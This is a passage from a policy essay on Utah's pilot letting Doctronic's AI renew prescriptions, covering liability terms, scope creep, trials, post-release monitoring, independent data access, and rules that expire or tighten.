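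It is also unclear who would pay if a renewal harmed a patient. The agreement preserves patients' right to sue, and Doctronic has malpractice insurance for its AI. But in its terms of service, the company stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The office proposed removing these terms for renewals, and the State of Utah later listed clearer liability terms among its improvements. According to Nonalgorithmic, however, researchers reported in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in August that the terms still capped damages and forced patients into individual arbitration.

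The state also agreed not to discipline doctors merely because their names appear on the AI's renewals. So a prescription could carry the name of a doctor who never saw the request and would not answer to the licensing authority for it. This is the reverse of Elish's moral crumple zone, in which a person takes the blame for a system they can't control.

Utah can waive only its own rules, and federal law also limits prescribing to licensed professionals. But the Food and Drug Administration has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

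Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy scholar, warned early on about "scope creep", in which approval for a limited use leads to much wider use. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October the state also had pilots with Legion, Nolla and August AI. Separate pilots could produce useful evidence about different uses. But if Utah keeps adding them before it has properly evaluated Doctronic, the promise to expand only as fast as the evidence supports will be less convincing.

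### Trials, monitoring and access to data

Governments can respond to unknown harms in ways that also reduce the uncertainty, such as requiring a randomised trial before release. This requirement makes most sense for products sold as treatment, such as therapy chatbots, because their makers promise a benefit that researchers can measure within weeks. It suits general-purpose chatbots less well, because people use them for too many purposes to test, and a company might replace a model before a year-long trial of it had finished.

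Trials also miss rare harms. If a chatbot seriously harms one user in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 users has only about a 26% chance of including one such case. Among a million users, there would be about 100. Monitoring after release could find them, but only if someone can distinguish harm caused by the chatbot from illness that would have happened anyway. Utah requires monthly reports from Doctronic and gives patients a way to complain. Hospital records would be more informative, because they could reveal harms that patients had not connected with a prescription renewal.

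Independent researchers need access to such data because companies have an interest in favourable results. In Utah, journalists obtained the figures that Doctronic had reported to the state, and ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the company's results. For chatbots, researchers would need access to conversations linked to medical records. Independent review doesn't protect the first people harmed, so a government may still need temporary restrictions when the possible harm is severe.

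### Rules that expire or tighten

A temporary rule could require officials to decide all refusals for three years, then lapse unless lawmakers renewed it. Alternatively, it could remain in force until a company showed that its software made no more serious errors than officials did. If the evidence stayed poor, the software could eventually take over under the first option, while officials would continue to decide under the second. The second option fits Sachs's version of precaution better, but it could keep a slow and inaccurate system in place if nobody paid for the research.

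Either rule should state in advance what evidence would change it. Doctronic's plan lists measures such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but it doesn't set a passing score. It also describes how human review will decrease, but not what error rate would require doctors to approve every renewal again. The state can tighten the rules or cancel the pilot at any time, and it has removed one drug from the list. But a fixed threshold would make it harder for officials to explain away a bad result after publicly supporting the project.

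### Whether a mandate would prevent the comparison

A permanent rule of human decision could make it harder to find out whether the rule is good, though it wouldn't prevent every test. An office could have software assess claims in secret while officials made the real decisions, then ask independent experts to judge both sets of results on a random sample. This would compare the accuracy of the software and the officials without putting any claimant at risk.

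But the test could not show whether claimants were healthier when they got an answer the same day, because they would all still wait for an official. It also could not show whether people gave the software different information once they knew it would decide. To learn either of these things, the office would have to let software decide some real claims. The Swedish breast-screening trial had a similar limit, because it had no group in which AI read the scans alone.

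A mandate could include an exception for approved randomised trials. The office in the invented example would need to assign about 6,700 claims to the machine and as many to officials to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between error rates of 4% and 5%. It could pay claimants in both groups until any appeal was over, so that a mistake did not leave them without money. Utah's pilot uses a legal exception but has no such control group. If the state randomly assigned willing patients to AI or ordinary renewal, it could compare how many days each group went without medicine and how often they needed hospital treatment.

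An office without a mandate could also lose the ability to compare software with officials if it let software decide every claim and dismissed the officials. It could avoid this by continuing to send a random 1% of claims to officials. With 1,000 claims a year, it probably couldn't detect a one-point difference in error rates, but it would have a good chance of noticing a serious failure.
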